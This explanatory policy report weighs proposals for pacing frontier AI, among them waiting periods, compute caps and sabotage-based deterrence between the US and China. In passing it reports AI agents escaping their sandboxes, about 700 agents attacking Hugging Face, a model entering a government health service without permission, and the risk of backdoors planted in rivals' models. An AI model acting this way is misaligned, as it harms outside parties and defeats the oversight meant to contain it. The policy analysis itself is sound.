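1. **Risk assessment.** Companies assess the risks each time they start training a new frontier model or using it internally, and they publicly disclose serious incidents.
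2. **Testing and auditing.** Government agencies, or outside organisations that they license, test every frontier model.
3. **Embedded evaluators.** All frontier companies have to admit them.
4. **A speed limit on recursive self-improvement.** A new model has to wait before it may help to improve its successors.
5. **Pacing the frontier.** Here Amodei favours blocking the training or deployment of models that pass certain capability thresholds unless safety and security have improved to match.

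The government could also block a model's release, or its training and internal use, if the risk to the public was unacceptable. Amodei wants a well-defined procedure for this, to prevent arbitrary or secret decisions. According to Parekh, the government already used such power in June 2026, when it took Anthropic's best models off the market for twenty days. Lifland doubts that any procedure can avoid contested judgement calls while the science of risk assessment is so immature, but would still prefer that the government make them, rather than the companies.

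The fourth principle, a waiting period, is the most novel. For the first 60 to 90 days, a frontier model with significantly greater capabilities could not be used to make future models more capable, and a qualified agency could extend the wait substantially. This would give people time to examine the model before it influenced the next one. Amodei would use the wait to draw a line between two ways of using AI in research. AI companies have used AI for years in tasks such as writing code that filters data, and nobody proposes to forbid that. At the other extreme, a model could build its successor, which builds its own successor, with no human involved or able to follow.

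Anthropic has started on a smaller scale. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that the company will try waiting 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier. It has also paused model launches and delayed its next model's pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, by at least six weeks. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay, and that the company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and protect its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft.

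### How much delay the steps would buy

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated the effect of these measures with a model of how AI speeds up AI research. It used two milestones. The earlier is AI that matches the best human AI researchers and so fully automates their work. The later is AI that can do nearly all white-collar work. These are the medians that Lifland gives:

| Measure | Assumption | Estimated delay |
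|---|---|---|
| 60–90 day wait | Starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model | About 2 months for full automation of AI research, 3.5–5 months for nearly all white-collar work |
| 14-day wait | Stays in force throughout the period of rapid self-improvement | About 2 weeks and about 4 weeks |
| Six-week pretraining delay | Other research continues | 2–3 days for dangerous capabilities |

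The later milestone moves further because each new generation of AI researchers starts late and the waits add up. The pretraining delay has so little effect because Anthropic's researchers keep improving their methods in the meantime, although Lifland thinks the model slightly understates the delay's effect.

All these figures are uncertain, and Lifland calls the assumption behind the first row generous. Amodei's rule would cover only significantly more capable models, so a company could avoid much of the wait by releasing many small upgrades.

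Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He and Lifland can both be right, because a company that slows down alone for six weeks may lose much of its lead while delaying dangerous AI by only a few days. This is a good argument for the coordination in Amodei's second step.

### Capping the compute for research

Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose capping the share of compute that each company uses for capability research. Each company would log everything it runs on its chips, classify the work by whether it helps make AI more capable, and publish the totals, which an independent auditor would check. In their example, capability research falls from 64% of a company's compute to 19%, while serving customers rises from 19% to 51% and safety and other research rises from 4% to 11%.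 They roughly estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay the intelligence explosion, the phase of runaway AI self-improvement, by a year.

A formula that Tadepalli borrows from Greenblatt gives a rough idea of how much this would slow progress. In it, the pace of software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45, where labour includes research done by AIs. If capability research falls from 64% of compute to 19% and labour stays the same, the pace drops to about 58% of what it was. But the AIs doing research run on the same chips, so labour would fall too. If it fell in the same proportion, the pace would drop to about 30%. The true figure would be somewhere in between, because the human researchers would keep working.

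The hardest part is deciding what counts as capability research, since safety work often makes models more useful too. To address this, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues suggested in August that companies devote at least 70% of compute to customers and at least 25% to safety research, and publish nearly all the code and results from the safety share. A company would gain little from hiding capability research in work that its competitors could read.

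In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, two of the forecasters, posting as elifland and romeo (2026), rate caps as similarly good to waiting periods or slightly better, and would ideally combine the two. A cap slows research immediately, while a waiting period has more of its effect later. Lifland (2026) argues in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* that waiting periods need the same audits, because a company could otherwise break the rule using chips that nobody monitors.

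The group disagrees more sharply with Amodei's fifth principle. The principle resembles what Westover (2026) calls safety-case-based pacing in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*. A company may deploy a model only after persuading outside auditors that it is safe and will stay under control. If they are not persuaded, development stops until the company addresses their concerns. Westover compares this to driving towards a cliff and planning to brake at the edge. Even a driver who knows exactly where the edge is may find that the brakes work more slowly than expected. And even if a company has not yet deployed anything dangerous, thieves can steal its methods and use them to do so.

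Westover's other main objection is that nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling case that a model capable of great harm is safe. Auditors would therefore have to rely on loose judgement, under heavy pressure to let progress continue, and could end up approving dangerous work. A compute cap avoids this because an auditor only has to measure what the chips are doing.

But a cap slows harmless progress as much as dangerous progress, and it doesn't reward companies for choosing safer methods. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues therefore thought a limit on risk itself would probably be ideal once assessors are ready for it. Their example was a limit of 1% existential risk per month, which would still add up to about 11% over a year. So the disagreement with Amodei is largely about whether risk assessment is already good enough to rely on. The Hugging Face incident, in which OpenAI's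 agents escaped their sandboxes during a safety-relevant test, suggests that it is not.

An economic model raises a separate doubt about cutting capability research. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, Gan (2026) asks whether extra compute for safety should come from research or from customers when a regulator limits both the loss of customer services and the delay to new capabilities. In the baseline, taking it from customers, mostly early on, cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% if the danger is lower to begin with. The best rule Gan tested that also cuts capability research lowers the chance by at most one more percentage point. Taking compute from customers is nearly the reverse of Larsen and Dean's plan, which gives customers far more compute. But Gan's result depends on how reliably compute produces safety knowledge, and a 51% chance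 of catastrophe would still be too high for most people who want a long slowdown.

### Would it help China?

If American companies slow down and Chinese companies do not, the gap between their models closes. Parrack (2026) argues in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* that the important American advantage is in compute, where the United States leads China by about nine to one, rather than the few months by which its models are ahead. A leading American company has roughly 3.5 times the compute of its Chinese counterpart, which might make its research 1.9 times as fast when their models are equally capable. The American company could therefore slow down, lose some of its lead, and still match China's pace using a fraction of its own chips.

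Even at parity, the United States could run far more AI. Suppose it has nine units of compute and China has one. If each puts half a unit into research, the United States has 8.5 units left for AI workers and defences, 17 times China's 0.5. This assumes that export controls hold and treats American compute as a single stock, although several competing companies divide it among themselves and Beijing might pool China's.

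Slowing down at home would slow China as well, according to Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, because Chinese companies would have weaker American models to learn from and less advanced methods to steal. China's speed in the earlier calculation therefore depends partly on America's, and a slowdown shrinks the lead by less than it seems to. The effect is only as large as China's reliance on American work, but it also means that the faster American companies advance without securing their models, the more China may gain from their work.

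Parrack also suggests that a steadier pace may not be much slower. Failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release set OpenAI back weeks to months in 2026, and the company has had to notify more than 100 organisations of misaligned activity by its agents. One company's bad year is thin evidence that careful development is as fast as rushing, but it does show that rushing can cause delays and other problems.

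### Should the companies set the pace?

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) thinks someone other than Amodei should decide the pace of AI development, because Amodei runs one of the companies he wants to slow down. Karpf agrees with Amodei that commercial competition can drive a race to the bottom, but points out that Anthropic was winning that race and preparing to sell shares to the public while advertising a possible market of $30 trillion. An industry-wide slowdown could suit a company that is already ahead.

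Voluntary steps are also hard for outsiders to check. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether the pretraining delay was a real sacrifice, since Anthropic might have just finished one round of pretraining and be moving its compute to later stages of training anyway. Another commenter defended the company's refusal to stop alone, arguing that if Anthropic thinks things have an 80% chance of going well when it moves fast and 60% when someone else does, stopping would lower the chance of a good outcome. The argument is sound if the numbers are right, but if every company that considers itself the most careful reasons this way, none of them will stop.

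Amodei's best reply is that he is asking for a law. He wants federal rules to set a minimum that states can exceed in most areas, and he wants companies to remain liable for harm caused by their carelessness even if they followed the rules. Mowshowitz, often a critic of Anthropic, strongly agrees on both points. Embedded evaluators would help too. It took outside investigators to establish that about 700 agents had attacked Hugging Face, and Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, found that OpenAI had still not disclosed everything. The reply is much weaker for the steps Anthropic has taken by itself, because the company can drop them until there is a law.

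### Is it enough?

Lifland's main complaint is that the plan is far too small. He argues that making the risk very low would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead, so the United States needs an agreement with China. The AI Futures Project would pause AI research as soon as possible, to buy time and to show China that the United States is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate a deal such as its own Plan A. It would resume research only if China seemed determined to race regardless, and then as slowly as possible without losing.

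Mowshowitz objects to Amodei's theory that Anthropic makes the industry safer through a "race to the top", in which a leading company adopts good practices and others copy them to attract staff and customers. Mowshowitz grants that this can work, but considers even Anthropic's practices "woefully inadequate" for superintelligence, in which case the leader pushes its competitors to move faster without making them safe.

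Amodei still rejects a pause, because of authoritarian rivals and because AI's benefits are great. He believes that people can make the risks very small with the right choices, and says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that safe AI was impossible. His disagreement with people who want a pause is mostly about how hard alignment is. If another year or two of research would solve most of the problem, slowing down only as much as the lead allows could be enough. If it takes ten years, the measures in his essays will mainly be useful as practice and as a way to build the auditing that a stricter agreement would need.

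### What Washington has taken up

On 29 September 2026, less than three weeks after Amodei's first essay, AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. "Super Intelligence" is the government's name for all AI. The commitments are voluntary. Amodei says the Accord advocated industry-wide steps similar to embedded evaluators.

That matches the first of Amodei's three steps. The White House has also moved to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. Amodei welcomed this, and it is a small start on his third step. In November he was still asking for a speed limit. A binding limit would require action by Congress, where, as Lotz notes, the balance of power is about to shift and calls for new restrictions are growing.

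## Deterring a bid for dominance by threat of sabotage (Mutual Assured AI Malfunction)

The entente strategy and pacing both rely on the leading country to restrain itself. Under Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), rivals would restrain the leader by threatening to sabotage any project that looked like a bid for dominance. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) introduced the idea. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation; Eric Schmidt used to run Google; and Alexandr Wang ran the data company Scale AI at the time. The name echoes mutual assured destruction (MAD), the Cold War situation in which neither superpower could launch a nuclear attack without suffering one in return.

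### Why a rival would attack the project

Suppose the United States starts a crash programme to build superintelligence. If the Americans lose control of the AI, it endangers everyone, including the Chinese. If they keep control, they may gain weapons that China cannot counter, perhaps including a way to find its nuclear submarines or shoot down its missiles. So a Chinese government that cares only about its own survival has a reason to stop the programme, even if it doesn't know whether the Americans would keep control. The same reasoning applies with the countries reversed.

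Hendrycks and colleagues most want to deter fully automated AI research, the extreme form of recursive self-improvement. They imagine an AI that is as good as a world-class researcher and 100 times as fast, copied 10,000 times. Even if these copies made overall progress only ten times faster, a decade of development would fit into a year, and a lead of a few months could become a very large gap in capability. They use this argument to answer people who doubt that anyone could dominate while the United States and China are only months apart.

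Sabotage is also much easier than protection, at least for now. Advanced AI needs huge data centres, which a government cannot defend against hypersonic missiles. Burying one would take three to five times as long as building it normally, and the total cost could reach several hundred billion dollars. Spies and hackers could still get in. A government that expects a rival to wreck its project has little reason to start it. This could produce a stalemate that delays superintelligence without a treaty.

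### Keeping the threat from turning into a war

The threat follows an escalation ladder. A worried state begins with espionage. If it finds something alarming, it moves to covert sabotage to slow the project, then to open cyberattacks on data centres or their power supply, and then to physical strikes on them. It could then escalate to wider hostilities, including threats to targets unrelated to AI. Hendrycks and colleagues think physical strikes are probably unnecessary and deny that they are advocating attacks, just as people who analysed MAD were not advocating nuclear war.

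*Superintelligence Strategy* suggests several ways to make the standoff safer. Both sides would explain the escalation ladder in advance, so that nobody mistakes a limited cyberattack for the start of a war. They would build large data centres far from cities, as the superpowers did with missile silos. Inspectors would distinguish dangerous projects from data centres that only serve customers. Eventually, AI inspectors might report only whether a site had broken the rules, without revealing its secrets. Joint off-switches might also replace one-sided sabotage.

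One unusual proposal is that both sides should leave their AI projects open to attack. The precedent is the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited their missile defences. A country that could block retaliation would have been more tempted to strike first, so each side was safer if both stayed vulnerable.

Two other policies go with deterrence. One of them, nonproliferation, would keep advanced chips and dangerous models away from terrorists and small hostile states, which may not respond to threats as a superpower would. Governments would license chip sales and track each chip's location, and some chips could disable themselves after crossing a forbidden border. Companies would check the identity of customers seeking access to dangerous capabilities, and government testers would try to break the safeguards.

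Competitiveness would let each country keep growing stronger without racing to superintelligence. For the United States, this means making advanced chips at home, because a Chinese invasion of Taiwan could cut off its supply. It also means securing parts for drones, attracting foreign AI scientists, and preparing the law and the economy for automation.

Hendrycks and colleagues recommend security meant to stop terrorists but not the most capable governments. They think that keeping out a superpower would take years and drive away foreign researchers, including the many Chinese citizens at American companies. Their recommendation conflicts with pacing as Amodei practises it, since he delayed his company's next model partly to protect its weights from theft. It also conflicts with *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda which proposes that the United States threaten sanctions and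 other penalties against anyone who steals or sabotages its AI, because MAIM requires that rivals remain willing and able to sabotage each other's AI.

### A description and a recommendation

*Superintelligence Strategy* claims that MAIM already describes the world, because states have both the motive and the means to disable each other's AI projects. It also argues that governments should preserve and stabilise this situation. In their 2025 article *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, Wildeford and Delaney, who both worked at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, complain that the two claims are hard to tell apart, and mainly dispute the first.

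A state may have the motive and means for sabotage and still not act. Hendrycks and colleagues mention that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. It held back, and China tested a bomb in 1964.

In December 2025, Delaney, in *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, reviewed the debate and put rough probabilities on the descriptive claim, with the United States as the leader:

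1. China expects to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone builds superintelligence (70%).
2. If so, China delays American AI by at least six months through sabotage (60%).
3. If so, the United States backs down rather than risk a world war (60%).

Multiplying these gives about 25%. The figures are one person's judgement, and the steps affect each other, since China is less likely to attack if it expects the Americans to fight back. The estimate also combines very different actions. One commenter on the review thought China was about 95% likely to use the milder forms of sabotage, but only about 20% likely to launch direct strikes. Constant hacking that slows both countries a little seems much more likely than a standoff that stops them.

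The recommendation could be sound even if MAIM is currently unlikely, because governments could make MAIM more likely by preparing for it. MAIM could also be likely without being desirable.

### Adding sabotage to the two-state game

In the less dangerous case of the invented game from the start of the report, a state that races alone expects 80, and each state expects 66.5 if both go Slow. Suppose the slow state tries to sabotage the racer, and a racer whose project is wrecked gets 30. If sabotage succeeds with probability p, racing alone is worth 80(1 − p) + 30p, or 80 − 50p. Racing alone is then worth less than the 66.5 from both going Slow if p is above 27%.

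That bar is harder to meet than it sounds, because p is the chance that a rival notices the project, decides to attack it and succeeds. If each step is 65% likely given the ones before it, p is only about 27%.

A state that threatens sabotage must also promise to go Slow itself. Going Slow is worth 66.5 to its rival if both sides do it, but only 8 if the rival does it alone. A race certain to end in sabotage is worth 30, so a rival that expects no restraint in return will still race. Three RAND researchers, Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr, objected in a 2025 commentary that halting a project leaves a country about as badly off as losing it to sabotage. They are right if the country halts alone. If both halt, each is safer because the other has stopped, and the threat of sabotage helps protect that gain. Delaney thinks a China worried enough to sabotage American AI would probably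 also accept limits on its own.

In the game's more dangerous case, a lone racer already expects less than 66.5, and the difficulty is trusting the rival to go Slow. The threat of sabotage makes going Slow safer. Suppose sabotage succeeds half the time and, when it succeeds, leaves the slow state with 40. Suppose also that neither state uses it when both race. To go Slow, a state then needs to be only 17% sure that its rival will do the same, compared with 77% without sabotage.

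All this leaves out the cost of war. In the less dangerous case, a slow state facing a racer expects a score of 8 if it does nothing. With the same even chance of success, sabotage raises this to 24 if it does not start a war. If war scores 0, the same as an AI catastrophe, sabotage is worthwhile unless the chance of war exceeds two-thirds. The limit is high because defeat scores only 10. If war and AI catastrophe both score −100, the limit falls to about 23%.

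A threat of sabotage is most believable from a government that considers defeat almost as bad as annihilation, but such a government is also the most likely to start a war by carrying out the threat.

### Seeing the project

A dangerous AI project may be harder for a government to recognise than a missile launch. Satellites can show a data centre but not what the model inside can do. *Refining MAIM* (2025), by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety organisation, points out that even developers have trouble predicting how good their next model will be. Models can also improve a great deal after their main training, when developers refine them or give them better tools. Rehman and his co-authors fear that poor intelligence could lead a state to attack too early.

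In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) reply that this danger comes from the race to superintelligence and would exist without MAIM. Frightened states that cannot see what their rivals are doing may attack anyway, and inspections would make this less likely. They add that security at most AI companies is so lax that spies can learn a lot.

They are probably right about where the fear comes from. But a doctrine that makes sabotage normal also makes it easier to act on bad information, and mistakes weaken the deterrent. If a state that goes Slow still has a one-in-five chance of being sabotaged by mistake, going Slow is worth 59.2 instead of 66.5, and sabotage of real racers must succeed about 42% of the time, up from 27%, to make racing unattractive.

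MIRI also finds the argument for inspections circular. Hendrycks and colleagues expect the threat of sabotage to give states the leverage to demand inspections, but a state may need inspections before it can make a believable threat. A state could avoid this problem by threatening countries that refuse inspections. Hendrycks and Khoja come close to this when they say that a rival reveals its intentions by fortifying its project and rejecting talks. MIRI warns that such threats would have to cover more than dangerous AI projects and that states have good reason to resist blackmail. Agreeing on inspections in advance would also avoid the problem, but MAIM would then need much of the diplomacy it was supposed to do without.

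### Drawing the line

Even a state with good information has to decide what it will not tolerate. Wildeford and Delaney think a racing country could use "salami slicing", moving towards superintelligence in steps so small that none seems worth a war. MIRI has the same worry about automated research, because each new model speeds up AI researchers a little more.

Hendrycks and Khoja propose fully automated AI research as the red line for sabotage, and argue that deterrence can work even if the line is imprecise. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could lead to a nuclear response. Nobody has specified how destructive it would have to be, and no rival has taken down the American power grid. Delaney similarly notes that Russia is more careful when flying aircraft near NATO countries because it does not know exactly what would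 get one shot down.

These examples support ambiguity about the response more than ambiguity about what would provoke it. Everyone notices when a power grid goes down. By 2026 AI was already doing much of the work of improving AI, but a rival could not have named the day on which the Americans crossed a line.

Hendrycks and Khoja's other answer is that early, mild sabotage can itself serve as a warning to a rival that it has gone too far. This works only if the rival knows that it was attacked and by whom. Large training runs often go wrong without any interference, which is one reason covert sabotage is attractive, but it also means that engineers may blame a software fault when Beijing sabotaged the run as a warning. Hendrycks and Khoja say that MAIM does not depend on attribution, which is true of the damage sabotage does but not of its use as a warning.

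MIRI would draw the line much earlier, at making advanced chips or gathering enough of them in one place to train a frontier model. Factories and data centres are easier to see than a model's capabilities, and countries would have time to respond. But both countries would lose useful AI along with the dangerous kind. The proposal is closer to a halt enforced by threats than to the standoff Hendrycks and colleagues want, in which ordinary AI keeps improving.

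### Acting in time

A rival that sees automated research begin may still be too late to stop it. MIRI says the process might produce a decisive advantage within days or weeks. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections put the time to superintelligence at months to years, which they consider plenty. Delaney agrees that months to years is likely, but points out that if progress is slow enough, the follower can keep up or steal the leader's models, and so has less reason to sabotage them.

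Climbing the ladder takes time. If a state needs six weeks at each rung to act, wait for a reaction and decide what to do next, four rungs take 24 weeks. The state could just finish them during a six-month leap, but would get through only two during a three-month leap. It would then have to skip rungs or start before the automated research did, and skipping rungs removes the gradual warning that was supposed to prevent a war. This makes MIRI's earlier lines look better, despite their drawbacks.

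### What sabotage can destroy

Sabotage may only slow a project down. MIRI notes that developers watch training closely and can go back to a saved version if something goes wrong. It also cites Stuxnet, a computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges but probably affected only about 11% of the machines it could have reached. In role-playing exercises about a race between the United States and China, MIRI analyst David Abecassis often saw the two sides sabotage each other, but never saw sabotage halt AI development.

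The threat of a delay deters a racer much less than the threat of defeat. In the game, if a sabotaged racer loses some months but carries on and still gets a payoff of 60, sabotage has to succeed 67.5% of the time to deter it. If the payoff after sabotage is 66.5 or more, no success rate is high enough.

Hendrycks and Khoja concede that a determined state might race anyway, but think MAIM would still be useful. The state would have to divert money and effort from research to protection. The threat could also push it towards less dangerous methods, because rivals would reserve the most severe attacks for fully automated research. They stress that frontier AI needs billions of dollars' worth of hardware, in data centres so large and hot that developers cannot easily put them underground, out of reach of conventional strikes.

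This reply is good for now, but it weakens as algorithms become more efficient. The commenter on Delaney's review assumes that training gets about three times cheaper each year. A model that costs $1 billion to train would then cost about $4 million five years later, and a government could easily hide a training run that small. Wildeford and Delaney also expect developers to spread training over many sites. A country may therefore be able to sabotage the first superintelligence project much more easily than one that starts a few years later.

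### Escalation

Wildeford and Delaney's most serious objection is that a state threatened with sabotage can deter it in turn. They cite the 2018 American nuclear policy review, under which the United States might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. China might prefer the risk of American dominance to the risk of nuclear war, and its threats of sabotage would then not be believable. The United States could strengthen its deterrent by promising massive retaliation and fortifying its data centres. Wildeford and Delaney call that risky, but not obviously riskier than MAIM without clear lines.

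Physical strikes would be especially dangerous. According to Delaney, the United States could not be sure that a long-range Chinese missile was carrying a conventional warhead. *Against racing to AGI* (2025), which favours deterrence over racing, warns that if AI projects become very resistant to hacking and covert sabotage, only the threat of missiles will be left, and the standoff will be dangerously unstable. This risk is the best argument for leaving the projects vulnerable to sabotage.

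Hendrycks and Khoja see a bid for total dominance as aggression and sabotage as a form of self-defence. They argue that a clear escalation ladder is safer than the unplanned attacks that would happen without one. That comparison is fair if states would attack anyway, but if they would mostly do nothing, MAIM creates some of the danger it is meant to manage.

Experts disagree widely about how likely a preventive conflict is. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) places Hendrycks and colleagues at the high end of estimates and a RAND paper by Zachary Burdette and colleagues at the low end. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine either country going to war over a rival's seemingly harmless activity, especially while policymakers dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. But they think a state might risk nuclear war, as the United States did in the Cuban missile crisis,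 if a rival's AI were clearly and rapidly improving itself. A threat that nobody takes seriously until the last moment gives little protection before then and is very dangerous at that point.

### Prevention instead of retaliation

MAIM is supposed to stop a project before it succeeds, whereas nuclear deterrence punishes an attack after it happens. Wildeford and Delaney list features that made nuclear deterrence stable and that MAIM lacks or may lack, including an obvious trigger, a known attacker and near certainty that retaliation will succeed. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that they used mutual assured destruction only as an illustration, and that American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme are a closer parallel. They add that MAIM only has to hold for some years, until states can move to something more reliable.

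*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) expresses the difference in a formal model. A state considering a nuclear first strike has a probability π of destroying the enemy's arsenal, which wins it a prize V. If it fails, it suffers damage D, and the attempt costs I either way. Striking breaks even when

πV − (1 − π)D − I = 0, so V = (I + (1 − π)D) / π.

With invented values of D = 1,000 and I = 10, a state with a 90% chance of success would need a prize of about 122 to strike. With a 10% chance, it would need a prize of 9,100. Weapons that survive a first strike deter one by making π, the chance of success, small. In the model, a race to AGI has no such protection, because the loser is too weak to retaliate if the winner controls its AI, and both are ruined if the winner does not control it.

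The result supports the logic of prevention because it shows why a rival would have to act before the race is over. But nuclear deterrence was calmer, partly because a country with well-hidden submarines can wait out a false alarm and still retaliate later. A country that waits too long to sabotage a superintelligence project loses its only chance, so uncertainty pushes it to act. The Iranian parallel is not reassuring either, because Iran had no nuclear weapons with which to answer an attack, while the United States and China both have them.

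MIRI adds that threats to make an action fail are usually more stable than threats to punish it, if failure is almost guaranteed. If sabotage would only delay the project, the threatening state has to add punishment, such as attacks on unrelated targets, and MAIM loses its main advantage over ordinary threats of war.

### Is any stable balance possible?

Some critics go further and argue that MAIM cannot settle into an equilibrium, where neither side gains by changing course. They reason that the prize for building superintelligence first could be practically unlimited, so no delay or damage can outweigh it. In the game, the larger the prize, the more often sabotage has to succeed to deter a racer. If winning alone is worth 300 instead of 100, a lone racer in the less dangerous case expects 240, and sabotage has to succeed about 83% of the time. With an infinite prize, only sabotage that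 was certain to succeed would be enough.

But an infinite prize is an implausible assumption, because it would also justify racing at any risk of extinction short of certainty. Few leaders would accept that, since a government that already rules a rich and secure country has a lot to lose. If the prize is finite, a stable balance is possible, and the disagreement is about whether sabotage is reliable enough and the chance of war low enough to maintain it. No formal model settles this. In Roussel and colleagues' 2026 model, for example, each state can race or pause but cannot attack the other's project.

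### Making rivals less afraid

In 2026, several writers looked for ways to avoid a preventive war without relying as much on threats. Patell and Guest propose that the United States commit to not threatening other countries' survival, even if AI gave it the power to do so. The commitments might include public promises, rules written into AI systems about respecting other countries' sovereignty, and limits on who may use the most powerful models. Hendrycks and Khoja assert that states cannot trust each other with superintelligence, and Patell and Guest criticise them for not considering whether a state could build such trust.

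They acknowledge two serious difficulties. Like the entente's offer to share benefits, the promise may be easy to break with little consequence once AI has made a country overwhelmingly powerful. And the leaders who make it may change their minds or lose office. But a rival only has to be confident enough of its safety not to start a war, and it may already doubt that AI will bring dominance at all.

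In the game, such a commitment would raise the loser's score. If losing is worth 40 instead of 10, a slow state that does nothing expects 32. Sabotage with an even chance of success raises this only to 36, so the state should attack only if the chance of war is below about 11%, down from two-thirds. Combining reassurance with MAIM therefore makes war less likely but gives up some deterrence, because the threat of sabotage is less believable.

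*The AGI Rideout Strategy* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes making the AI ecosystem more resilient, so that attacks are less tempting and disrupt American progress less. Mueller was one of the three RAND authors who criticised MAIM in 2025. Another was Mazarr, whose *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* proposes a mixture of mutual restraint, assurance and resilience. Resilience would reduce the vulnerability that Hendrycks and colleagues want to preserve. Although it protects careful projects from attacks made in error, it protects reckless projects equally well.

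### What happens with the extra time

Hendrycks and colleagues want the standoff to be temporary. They hope that rising wealth and better relations will eventually allow slow, internationally supervised automated AI research, with very little tolerance for risk and an agreed division of the benefits. This arrangement resembles Plan A, which includes a related threat called mutually assured compute destruction.

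Whether MAIM makes the world safer depends partly on how much alignment research happens during the delay it causes. Delaney suggests comparing the chance of solving alignment with and without the delay, and weighing the futures that would follow. As an example with invented numbers, suppose a race won by the United States gives a 50% chance of solving alignment and a future worth 100, for an expected value of 50. MAIM raises the chance to 80% but leads to a future shared with China, which an American might value at 70, for an expected value of 56. MAIM is then better unless it carries more than about an 11% risk of a war, valued at 0. If the delay raises the chance of solving alignment only to 70%, MAIM's expected value is 49, which is worse than the race even with no risk of war.

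The threat of sabotage doesn't make anyone do that research. A company or government can avoid sabotage by staying below the line, and use the time to prepare to cross it quickly. *Superintelligence Strategy* recommends safeguards for automated research, such as isolating the AI from the outside world, monitoring it and having people review its work. But it predicts that even its best current safeguards would fail in a full-speed attempt, and it describes control as a continuing process rather than a problem that researchers can solve once.

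Covert sabotage could also make safety work harder. Delaney suggests that China might plant hidden flaws in American models, or merely claim to have, and that the Americans might then stop trusting their own AI for sensitive work. If a model behaved strangely, alignment researchers would have to work out whether their training had gone wrong or somebody had tampered with the model, and they would have good reason not to share the evidence with researchers in the country they suspected.

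## Competing on capabilities while cooperating on safety

Countries that threaten to sabotage each other's AI have good reason to hide their accidents. A gentler strategy is to keep racing but share whatever reduces the dangers they have in common, since no country gains if a rival loses control of a system or if terrorists misuse a rival's models. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025), which came out of a meeting of more than 100 people from 11 countries, compares this to Boeing and Airbus, which compete for sales but work together on aviation safety.

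The strategy's main attraction is that neither country has to slow down or trust the other much. In *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026), Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University says that a system for reporting AI incidents only requires both sides to acknowledge that they share vulnerabilities. The American and Chinese governments have agreed to try a small version of the strategy. But safety cooperation can involve very different kinds of help, some of which would also make a rival's AI stronger.

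### What each kind of cooperation gives away

*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) lists four ways cooperation could backfire. It could make AI more capable everywhere, or help the rival more than one's own country. It could expose secrets, such as weak points in a country's digital infrastructure. It could also give the rival an opportunity to do harm, for instance by hiding a backdoor in software that both sides use.

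Shared red lines probably give away the least to rivals. These are agreed limits, such as not releasing a model that can substantially help someone carry out a cyberattack. Bucknall and colleagues think shared protocols suit rivals well because they mostly contain what both sides already know. But countries sometimes use international standards to favour their own companies, and a government that has to report how close its models are to a red line also reveals how advanced they are.

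Incident alerts reveal more, because a country that sends one admits a failure. The details that would best help the other side protect itself, such as how an AI agent escaped and which software flaws it used, could also help it attack. But even a short alert could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding. *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that in June 2026, during an internal exercise at OpenAI, a model got into non-public parts of an Australian government health statistics service. If it had got into a Chinese ministry's computers instead, Beijing might have taken it for American espionage. However, a government could also pass off a real attack as an accident, so the other side would need some way to check the story.

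Both countries have an interest in keeping weapons out of the hands of terrorists. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) proposes screening orders for synthetic DNA and sharing filters that remove weapons-related material from training data. The screening reveals almost nothing about anyone's AI, but a filter is more sensitive because its contents show what a weapon-maker would want to read. The problem is urgent because open-weight models, which anyone can download, are only about 3 to 12 months behind the best closed ones. Their safeguards are fairly easy to remove, and nobody can recall a model once it is public.

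Companies would be more reluctant to explain how they catch suspicious users, because the same methods might catch firms that copy a model by distillation. In September 2026, three US agencies accused six Chinese firms of copying models this way in "malicious campaigns", which China denied.

Evaluation methods are harder to share. Testers have to get the best possible performance out of a model to find out how dangerous it could be, and their techniques can also make it more useful. Bucknall and colleagues give the example of telling a model to "think step by step", which greatly improved results on many tasks. A good test of a dangerous ability also gives developers a target, and tests involving nuclear or biological weapons may depend on secret knowledge.

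Evaluations can also expose a rival's weaknesses. Jeannette Chu, a former export-control official at the US embassy in Beijing, recommends talks with China partly for this reason. In *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026), she argues that without talks the United States would lose the chance to understand China's vulnerabilities, let alone exploit them. This argument may persuade the US government to hold talks, but it also gives the Chinese government a reason to disclose less in them.

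Countries can limit the sensitive information they reveal when they cooperate on safety testing. They can share the software that runs tests without sharing the most sensitive test questions, and they can start with less sensitive subjects such as false or biased answers. Each country could also help the others test models in languages it knows better than they do.

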